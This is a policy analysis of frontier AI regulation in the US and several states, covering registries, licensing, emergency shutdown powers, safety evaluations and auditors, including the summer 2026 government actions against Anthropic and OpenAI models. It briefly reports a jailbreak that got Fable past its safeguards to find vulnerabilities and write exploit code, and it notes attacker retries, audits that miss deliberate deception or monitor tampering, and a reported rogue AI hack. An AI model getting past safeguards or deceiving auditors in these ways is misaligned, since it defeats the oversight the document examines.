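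McKernon and colleagues want the registry to be "pragmatically confidential and secure". Their registry needs more protection than New York's, from which a thief would learn little beyond addresses and shareholders. It would hold the architecture, training data, hardware and security arrangements of every leading model in a single database, which would interest competitors and foreign intelligence services. The security descriptions could also help someone steal the weights.

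Thieves have targeted regulatory filings before. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system, and stole company results, which traders used before they were published. The Commission brought charges against nine defendants in January 2019.

Each additional office that receives these filings gives attackers more staff and accounts to target. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and confidential risk summaries. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports over an existing platform for financial regulators. The platform should be safer than email, but each state that joins would still add to the risk.

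The simplest way to protect developers' confidential information is to collect less of it. A regulator rarely needs a full account of a developer's security in its own files if inspectors can read it at the company's offices. It can publish the company, model name, release date and whether the weights are public, and keep the technical details in a restricted file. Open-weight developers have less to protect in that file, because publishing the weights also reveals the model's size and most of its architecture, but they may still want to keep their training data and methods confidential.

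### Fees, renewals and penalties

The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to charge large developers enough to cover the cost of the register. New York charges them "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the whole law, including incident reporting. The statute does not specify the basis for these shares, which matters because so few companies will pay. If the office cost $10 million a year and eight companies registered, equal shares would be $1.25 million each. For a company with just over $500 million in revenue, that is about 0.25 per cent, while for the largest technology companies it is negligible. Shares based on revenue would be fairer to smaller companies.

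Annual renewal suits facts that change slowly, such as addresses and owners, but is too slow for a model register, since a leading developer may release several models in a year. Both American texts also require an update when the filed facts materially change or a frontier model changes owner. Someone who downloads weights under a licence doesn't become the owner, but drafters should state this, because a developer might otherwise wonder whether each release triggers a renewal.

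The daily penalties look small next to what the companies spend on AI. Ignoring the federal register for a year would cost $3.65 million, while a large developer under the bill has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Doing the same in New York would cost $365,000 plus the unpaid assessment.

Section 4 of the bill also sets a general penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day and lets the Attorney General seek an injunction. The text doesn't specify whether the general penalty can apply on top of the $10,000 penalty. But because an unregistered large developer may not operate a frontier model, a court could presumably order it to stop until it filed.

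McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration first by requiring third parties to use only registered models, and second through fines set as a percentage of annual turnover. The first measure should work well for closed models, since a business has a contract with the seller and can check the register before signing. With open-weight models, people could break the rule by continuing to use a registered model they had downloaded lawfully after its developer missed a renewal. To prevent this, the law could treat a model as permanently registered if its developer had a valid filing on the day of release.

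### How registration can turn into approval

The New York and federal texts both make a current filing a condition of doing business. Neither lets officials refuse a filing because of the model's risks, but neither says that a filing takes effect on receipt, so an official could delay one by calling it incomplete. New York's office has more room to do this, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" and DWT describes the department's rule-making authority as broad. The office might add evaluation results to the form and treat a statement without them as not filed. The federal bill fixes the list of contents and lets the Under Secretary decide only the form and manner of filing.

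In China, registration of generative AI services already works as a licence in practice, though the authorities still call it a filing. Before launch, a company submits test results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, officials try out the service, and the company waits for its filing number. Under the separate rules on algorithms, companies can file up to ten working days after launch.

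New York legislators have proposed to take a similar step openly. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a second bill, which State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced at the end of October. The bill would let DIGIT, the office that keeps the register, limit the computing that developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. Developers would also report each quarter how much of their AI research they have automated. The bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, partly to reach well-funded companies that have no public product yet.

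The second bill is only a proposal, and it came from elected legislators, not from officials expanding a registration form. But it shows why developers might resist even a light registration duty. Once a state knows who the frontier developers are and has an office that deals with them, it can impose stricter rules with less work. McKernon and colleagues see this as a benefit because they want the registry to be a base for later regulation. People who want registration to go no further can ask for a list of required fields that the regulator cannot add to, a filing that takes effect on receipt, and a clause barring the regulator from refusing or delaying the filing because of the model's capabilities.

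### What registration would cost an open-weight developer

The FRONTIER Act defines deployment to include making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing weights counts. An open-weight developer above the size thresholds would therefore register on the same terms as a closed one. A company lawyer should need a few days at most to complete the form, and less at renewal, because any company that has raised $1 billion already keeps a list of its shareholders.

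The fee is harder to predict. If the federal register cost $2 million a year and ten companies shared it equally, each would pay $200,000. Laboratory B, the invented open-weight developer with $200 million in revenue over three years, would pay about 0.3 per cent of its average annual revenue. A model-level register would add staff time for each release, though open-weight developers usually publish much of the information already in a technical report with the model.

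Registration should also be the easiest duty for open-weight developers to accept, because they can comply with it fully. They don't have to watch what users do, block requests or retrieve copies, and nobody can hold back a release because of what the form contains. One entry in the proposal by McKernon and colleagues, the description of monitoring after deployment, assumes a closed model. An open-weight developer can describe how it monitors its own servers, if it runs any, and state that it can't see other copies. The law should accept that as a complete answer and make clear that the developer need not track or report versions other people make from its weights.

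Registration is such a light burden that legislators could extend it to developers they exempt from audits and safety frameworks. Laboratory A built the same model as Laboratory B but falls outside the federal register because its revenue was only $30 million. If section 4(k) applied to every developer above 10^26 operations, with the fee waived below the large tier, Laboratory A would have to register, but it would only need to file a short form.

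## Requiring approval before training or release

Licensing, unlike registration, would let officials refuse permission. It can include several different powers, and a regulator would have much less information when deciding whether a company may train a model than when deciding whether it may sell a finished one.

### What a government could license

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) divides development into assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it, and considers a licence for each stage. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, while OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A government could instead license the company once, before it begins any frontier work, and withdraw the licence if the company breaks the conditions. Sam Altman proposed a licence of this kind to the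 Senate in 2023. Smith counts open release as a form of deployment, but it needs a separate decision because a regulator can't reverse it later.

| Licence | What the regulator decides | Main evidence | When the developer needs an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| To operate as a company | Whether the company is competent and honest enough to build frontier models | Ownership, governance, security, safety staff, past conduct | Before its first frontier training run, then at each renewal |
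| To train a model | Whether the company can protect the weights, and will test the model during training and stop if necessary | Planned compute, data-centre security, testing plan, results from earlier models | Before the chips it has reserved become available |
| To deploy a closed model | Whether the model is safe enough with its safeguards and monitoring in place | Capability tests, red-teaming of the safeguards, monitoring plan | Between the end of training and the planned launch |
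| To publish weights | Whether the model is safe enough once other people can remove its safeguards | Capability tests without safeguards, comparison with models already available | Before the upload, since a later refusal has little effect |

Training is the hardest stage to judge, because the model doesn't exist yet. Officials can inspect a building and read a testing plan, but they can only guess what the model will be able to do. Smith still wants rules at this stage, because a foreign government could steal the weights from a badly protected data centre before the developer applies to deploy the model. Waiting for approval can also be expensive. If the 50,000 chips in the earlier example rent for $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 30 days costs $72 million. A company could avoid most of that cost by applying early or giving the chips other work.

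A law that sets a deadline for approval must also specify what happens when officials miss it. It could let a company launch a closed model, since the regulator can still order the company to withdraw it later. Under the same rule, a backlog at the agency would let an open-weight developer publish weights that cannot be recalled. But if a missed deadline counted as a refusal, an understaffed agency could block the developer without giving a reason. The developer would then need the right to ask a court to order a decision. In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights might also conflict with free-speech protections.

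Smith suggests the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency as the regulator. Commerce has experience with export controls and model testing, and Energy has the national laboratories and has long handled nuclear secrets. Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in the agency, and warns that most machine learning experts work outside government.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

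Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, called for licensing in a 2023 policy framework. The bill they introduced on 29 September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), is less strict. It would require developers to take part in government testing before release but would not make release depend on the results.

The bill would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue, so it would cover both of the hypothetical laboratories described earlier. A developer's duties would begin when it takes steps to start a training run, but it would not need permission to train. On request, it would have to give the Energy Department its code, training data, weights and details of the model's architecture. The department would run classified tests, including attacks by red teams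 as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies, and send the developer a formal report on the risks.

The bill prohibits developers that do not take part from deploying their systems, and its definition of "deploy" explicitly includes open-source release. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no upper limit. A developer in violation for a year would owe at least $365 million, compared with $3.65 million for ignoring the FRONTIER Act's register.

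The bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to refuse a release because of a bad result. A developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and publish the weights the next day. Preventing this would require deciding how much risk is too much, which the sponsors left for later. The bill also sets no deadline for the department to finish testing and doesn't define when a developer has finished participating. Officials could keep asking for more material or leave a test open, and a cautious company would wait because of the fines. Drafters could fix this by treating the duty as complete a fixed number of days after the developer hands over the model and the requested documents.

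The Secretary of Energy would have 360 days from enactment to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The programme would also develop options, including "potential nationalization", for managing AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

*Review* (2025), from the blog Chemical Facility Security News, notes that the bill provides no new money. It argues that the duty to supply information, backed by the fines, is already regulation and would certainly grow into more active regulation. The duty is a form of regulation, but its growth is less certain because the department could not start licensing on its own. Even changing the definition of covered systems would require a joint resolution of Congress.

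### Why approve models in advance

One argument for requiring approval in advance is that some harm can't be undone and published weights can't be recalled. The argument is weaker for closed models because a company can switch them off within hours, though a serious attack might take less time than that. An approval rule based only on irreversibility would therefore cover the publication of weights and perhaps security during training, and leave most closed services to enforcement after release.

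Another argument for requiring approval is that the threat of a lawsuit can't fully deter a developer from risking more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion in damage, so the expected harm is $5 billion. If the developer has $20 billion in assets, its expected loss in compensation is at most 1 per cent of that, or $200 million. A release with an expected profit of $1 billion would look attractive to the company even though the expected harm is five times as large. Compulsory insurance would help only if an insurer could cover losses on that scale.

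One argument against requiring approval is that developers don't collect the full benefit of a release. A model that finds software flaws also helps the people who repair them, many of whom have no contract with the developer. OpenAI made this point in June 2026, when it objected that government limits on access kept its best tools from cyber defenders, among others. A regulator who is blamed for disasters but not for lost benefits may refuse too many models. An approval rule could reduce this bias by requiring officials to weigh benefits as well as risks, as the FRONTIER Act requires of its independent verifiers, but estimates of both would be rough.

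### Objections to licensing

Smith, who favours licensing, warns that complicated rules could entrench a few powerful companies. A large company can afford to station staff with the regulator. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions during the government's tests of GPT-5.6 in summer 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A start-up with one good model and a small staff would struggle to do the same. A high compute threshold would exempt most start-ups, and the government could pay for the tests, but neither measure fully protects a company like Laboratory A, which has a frontier model but little revenue.

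Delayed approval harms customers as well as developers, and competitors abroad may not have to wait. A statutory deadline limits the harm if the agency has enough staff to meet it. If it doesn't, officials will either approve models they have barely examined or find reasons to declare applications incomplete.

The lack of an agreed safety standard is harder to overcome. Smith wrote in January 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was in its infancy. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* that there was still no agreed standard for when a government should act on a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker still has to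 do, and how easily others could find it. Such scores would help officials compare jailbreaks, but legislators would still have to choose the score at which a model must come off the market.

Supporters of licensing can reply that waiting for a perfect standard lets each developer choose its own. A regulator could start by asking only whether a new model gives attackers substantial help that existing models don't. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would move more slowly, collecting several months of test results before officials recommend standards.

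Some people who want strong rules worry that licensing could be abused for political ends. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make such favouritism easier to challenge. The danger exists even without a licensing law, because a government can improvise with powers it already has, as the United States did in June 2026.

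### The summer of 2026

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House then drafted an order on testing such models, but postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness. The draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model. The final version, which President Trump signed on 2 June, allows up to 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

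Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model meets the classified threshold, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. According to the Federal Register text, the 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. The order does not give officials the power to block a release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing or releasing models. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted the drawback that the government may learn nothing about a model if a major developer declines to take part.

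Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026).

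The department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that imposes an export licence requirement on a single company without public rulemaking. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, it sends such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the department's two stated legal grounds as a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule on exports that could reach foreign military-intelligence services.

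Treating remote use of a model as an export was the legally doubtful step. The department's export bureau had concluded in three advisory opinions, the last in 2014, that its controls did not cover remote use of software. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the department already had that power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, nevertheless considered the legal basis at least plausible on its face. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority.

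The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. One of the models it tested was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company against which an American licensing law would be hard to enforce.

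Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. The government's evidence is harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. He also said that the letter had not gone through the multi-department review that export licence applications receive, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

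On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use it, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, and staff and computing power for the tests. Fortune (2026) reported after the partial clearance that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy officials, so other developers could learn little from the case about how to pass.

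OpenAI began a restricted preview of GPT-5.6 on the day of the second letter. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked for the restrictions. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer. The preview went to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said that it was acting at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". After further tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI announced on 7 July that the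 public launch would be on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### Whether this was licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the government had in effect created a licensing system, because officials were setting the standard, choosing the early users and deciding when the public could have a model. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote two people who reached similar conclusions. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the arrangement a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who had left the administration and become a critic of it, called the arrangement "informal" licensing without consistent rules.

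The administration rejects this description. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted", that companies decide when and how widely to release their models, and that any testing with the government is voluntary. The official said the June order rules out mandatory licensing.

The order's text is narrower than that. Section 3(c) only prevents officials from using that section as authority for a licensing requirement, and section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Commerce used one of those powers ten days later to impose export controls. The controls were hard to reconcile with the order's spirit but did not violate its wording.

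Anthropic's models literally needed a government licence, although the requirement came after release and applied only to foreigners. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait and described its decision as voluntary, but it agreed two weeks after Commerce had forced a close competitor's best models offline. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's route. A prudent company would treat a request made in those circumstances as a condition of release. GPT-5.6 was licensed in practice, though not in law, if licensing means keeping a model off the general market until officials agree.

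The summer's events are better evidence against improvised licensing than against licensing by statute. Critics complained about secret criteria and the lack of any appeal, both of which Congress could fix. Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe deployments if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for such a power, with protection against political favouritism, in an essay published shortly before the letter arrived. The delays were also fairly short, though officials were dealing with only two companies and could give each a lot of attention.

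Both cases involved closed models. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to copy them before the letter arrived, and neither the shutdown nor the new classifier would have affected those copies.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Reports suggest it leaves out open-weight models. By 13 October the text was still secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who had seen it. Developers may get more answers after the November elections. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more congressional oversight and advises companies to check that any voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators.

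### Free release with a power to stop

Congress could let developers release models without permission but give officials a limited power to intervene. Under Section 8 of the July text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage described earlier.

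The Secretary could issue the 45-day provisional order on a preliminary finding, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger were too imminent for that, the order could take effect without notice. The 90-day final order would require a full written finding, and each renewal would require a new one. If a final order immediately followed a provisional order, the two could keep a model off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding to renew the final order.

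According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, each order must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask to expedite the hearing, then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington and on appeal. Congress would receive every order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

These rules would have changed the dispute over Fable, even though the 18-day shutdown would have fitted easily within the time limit for a provisional order. Commerce would have had to show a present or impending risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's evidence that older models could do the same things would have been a strong defence at the hearing. With notice and time to fix the problem, Anthropic might have added its new classifier without switching anything off.

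The bill would also make section 8 the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This may not rule out another export-control letter, because the department could cite a different ground, such as the risk that a foreign military would obtain the technology. To close that gap, the bill would have to bar officials from using other laws against substantially the same danger.

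An emergency power works only if officials learn of the danger in time. Under the bill, an independent verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the very largest developers would need a verifier, so Laboratory B could publish its weights without one. The Secretary could lawfully block publication, but might have no reason to look at the model until a serious incident occurred. Officials would also need staff who could judge technical evidence quickly, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing so little to set up the office that would implement it.

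Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and sets penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

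Descriptions of the bill's trigger differ. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, while Tom's Hardware describes a power that applies when a deployed model causes such harm. The first version would let officials act on a forecast, which makes it more useful and easier to abuse. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raises the objection that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The FRONTIER Act's hearing and court review partly address that objection, though a court may hesitate to overrule the government on classified evidence.

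A duty to keep a working off switch suits closed models. If the law required control over every copy, including those other people run, a company above the revenue threshold could not publish the weights of a covered model, even if tests had found no dangerous capability in it.

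## Writing a safety evaluation requirement and choosing who tests

Officials deciding on a licence or an emergency order need to know what a model can do, and they would learn most of this from safety evaluations. If a law only requires developers to "evaluate" their models, developers can choose which dangers to test for, how to test for them and what counts as a pass. Drafters can fix some of these choices in the statute and leave others to an outside tester.

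### The steps of an evaluation

A developer that wants to know whether its model could help an amateur attack a hospital's computer network starts by describing the harm, including who the attacker is, what help the model would give and how much damage would follow. Small differences in a law's wording change what the developer has to look for. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) counts "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The test in the federal FRONTIER Act is whether the help is publicly available, so help that is new but falls short of an expert's would count only under the federal bill.

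The developer then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which the model needs more protection. In this case it might be breaking into a replica of the hospital's network in one attempt out of ten, without human help. Both texts let the developer choose its own threshold. The law should at least require the developer to write the threshold down before testing, because a developer that has already seen the score can set the threshold just above it.

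The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the most that the model can do. The developer gives the model suitable tools, plenty of computing power and repeated attempts, and uses a version that doesn't refuse requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers need versions without safeguards to estimate the worst case. A low score alone doesn't show whether the model is weak or the testers gave up too early.

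The developer also tests the safeguards by having red teams attack the product customers will use, with its filters and monitoring in place. The results hold only for that configuration, since relaxing a filter or adding a tool can make the same weights riskier. Published weights need different tests, because users can remove the safeguards.

Finally, the developer compares the results with the threshold, decides whether to release the model or use it internally, and reports what it found. A useful report includes failed and abandoned tests, the model version, the tools and the number of attempts, so that others can repeat the tests.

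| Step | What the law should fix | What it should leave to standards |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | Types and scale of harm | Detailed attack scenarios |
| Set the threshold | A duty to set it before testing; who can reject a weak one | The score on a particular test |
| Draw out ability | Testing without refusals, with the resources a realistic attacker would have | Tools, prompts and number of attempts |
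| Test the safeguards | Testing of the version users will get, and retesting after major changes | Attack techniques |
| Compare with the threshold | A duty to state the uncertainty | Statistical methods |
| Decide | A named officer; what must happen if the model exceeds the threshold | Choice of extra safeguards |
| Report | Recipients, deadlines, minimum contents, limits on redaction | Format |

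Testing methods belong in standards rather than in statute because they go out of date quickly. Anthropic's first cybersecurity evaluation, in February 2025, used 40 hacking challenges. By 2026 the company was also testing whether models could find new vulnerabilities, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. The Under Secretary of Commerce would instead set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year.

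This argument doesn't apply to deciding which harms to test for or what happens after a bad result, because those are political choices that Congress can make without better tests.

### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard, and it blocks every one. Let p be the chance that the safeguard fails on any single attempt. The chance of a clean result is then (1 − p)^300. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of p at which testers would see a clean result only 5% of the time:

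(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives this upper limit approximately. The true rate may be zero, but the result is also consistent with almost 10,000 failures in a million similar attempts.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this still permits in a million attempts |
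|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 100 |
| 3 million | About 0.0001% | About 1 |

An attacker can also try repeatedly. If the safeguard fails 1% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A closed developer may notice the first 50 attempts and suspend the account.

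The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real attacks, and both assumptions are often wrong. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to one trial than to 300, because a filter that blocks one will probably block the rest. Real attackers look for the weakest point and share what works. A statute that required only that developers run 300 trials would encourage them to run 300 easy ones. A better statute would require developers to report how many trials they ran, how they chose them and what failure rate the results don't rule out.

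The same arithmetic applies to tests for dangerous abilities. If a model fails a difficult hacking task 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

### Following a framework and having a good one

A company whose safety framework promised only one easy test a year could run the test and pass a compliance audit. Judging whether the framework is adequate requires more expertise than checking compliance and leaves more room for disagreement.

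METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, made such a judgement in May 2026 when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued there that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. An auditor checking only whether Anthropic had written the report could have passed it.

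The annual audits in Illinois, which start on 1 January 2028, only check compliance. They cover the Act's entire section on frameworks, which also deals with transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and false statements. The auditor and the audited company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that the delay gives the field about a year and a half to build auditing capacity.

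The Illinois developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. But the Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some of them. An explicit right of access would be clearer.

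The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act is narrower. Large developers would have to hire an auditor by the registration deadline. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own framework, but the clause doesn't require the auditor to compare that framework with the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. Laboratory B, the invented open-weight developer in the large tier, could therefore pass its audit with a framework that falls below the federal minimum. Adding one sentence to require the comparison could fix this.

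Only very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge adequacy. The June draft of the legislation had given licensed verifiers both jobs for all large developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Under the July text, the verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate. If the verifier concluded that new information undermined an earlier finding, it would have to file a supplemental report within seven days.

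A bad report would not automatically stop a release. The developer must respond to it, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to adopt the recommended fixes. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but it is unclear whether those rules would bind developers or only the verifiers. Congress should settle that in the statute, because an evaluation is of little use if the developer can ignore an adverse judgement.

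### How deeply an outsider should look

An audit required by law can be independent and still be shallow. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. They say their cost estimates have "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Typical work | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months with one system, some internal documents and a few interviews | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
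| 2, moderate | Months of testing, wider interviews, repetition of some of the company's own tests | Problems in systems outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years of continuous access to all models and relevant decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and records by several teams, with surprise inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

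Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When they wrote in January 2026, level 3 was very difficult to reach and level 4 looked infeasible. Audits at levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch a company that tries to deceive its auditor.

Their proposal covers the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might examine a well-protected public chatbot and never see a more capable model that staff use internally with fewer restrictions. The auditor also has to confirm that the version it tested is the one customers receive.

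Neither the Illinois Act nor the FRONTIER Act sets an audit level. Both give auditors access to whatever is reasonably necessary, which could mean anything from a quick document review to months of work. A regulator could require level 1 audits for large developers and level 2 for very large ones. A level 1 audit at the top of the estimated cost range would cost Laboratory B about 0.9 per cent of its average annual revenue of $67 million. However, Brundage and colleagues designed the framework for closed models and say only part of it is relevant to open weights.

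### Who should run the tests

The developer knows its model best, can test it throughout training, and can repair a fault the same day. But if the developer does the testing, the company that wants to launch the product also decides whether it is safe, and its safety staff may face pressure to narrow a test or approve a release early. Staff who built a safeguard may also miss an attack that an outsider would think of.

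A private verifier brings a fresh perspective and can compare several companies. But it depends on those companies for income, and they may choose the most lenient verifier. Financial auditing has had this problem for decades, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who rely on a few large clients. They suggest disclosing financial ties, requiring a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers, and finding ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

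The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on the threat of revoking a verifier's licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Fathom, an organisation that advocates independent verification, argues that competition between licensed verifiers will improve their methods. Competition could equally reward leniency, especially because verifiers would have so few very large developers as clients. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so officials would have to notice bad work themselves. They could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings.

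A government institute doesn't need the developer's money, and it can use classified information about weapons that a private firm may never see. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found problems that developers then fixed. They still favour a mostly private system under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. Government testers may also face political pressure, as the events of summer 2026 suggested.

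| Tester | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full access, early and continuous testing | Wants to release the model | Routine tests of every model |
| Independent verifier | Outside view, comparison across companies | Paid by the companies it judges | Repeating a sample of tests and judging the framework |
| Government institute | Classified knowledge, no need for fees | Limited staff, exposure to politics | Weapons-related tests and checks on verifiers |

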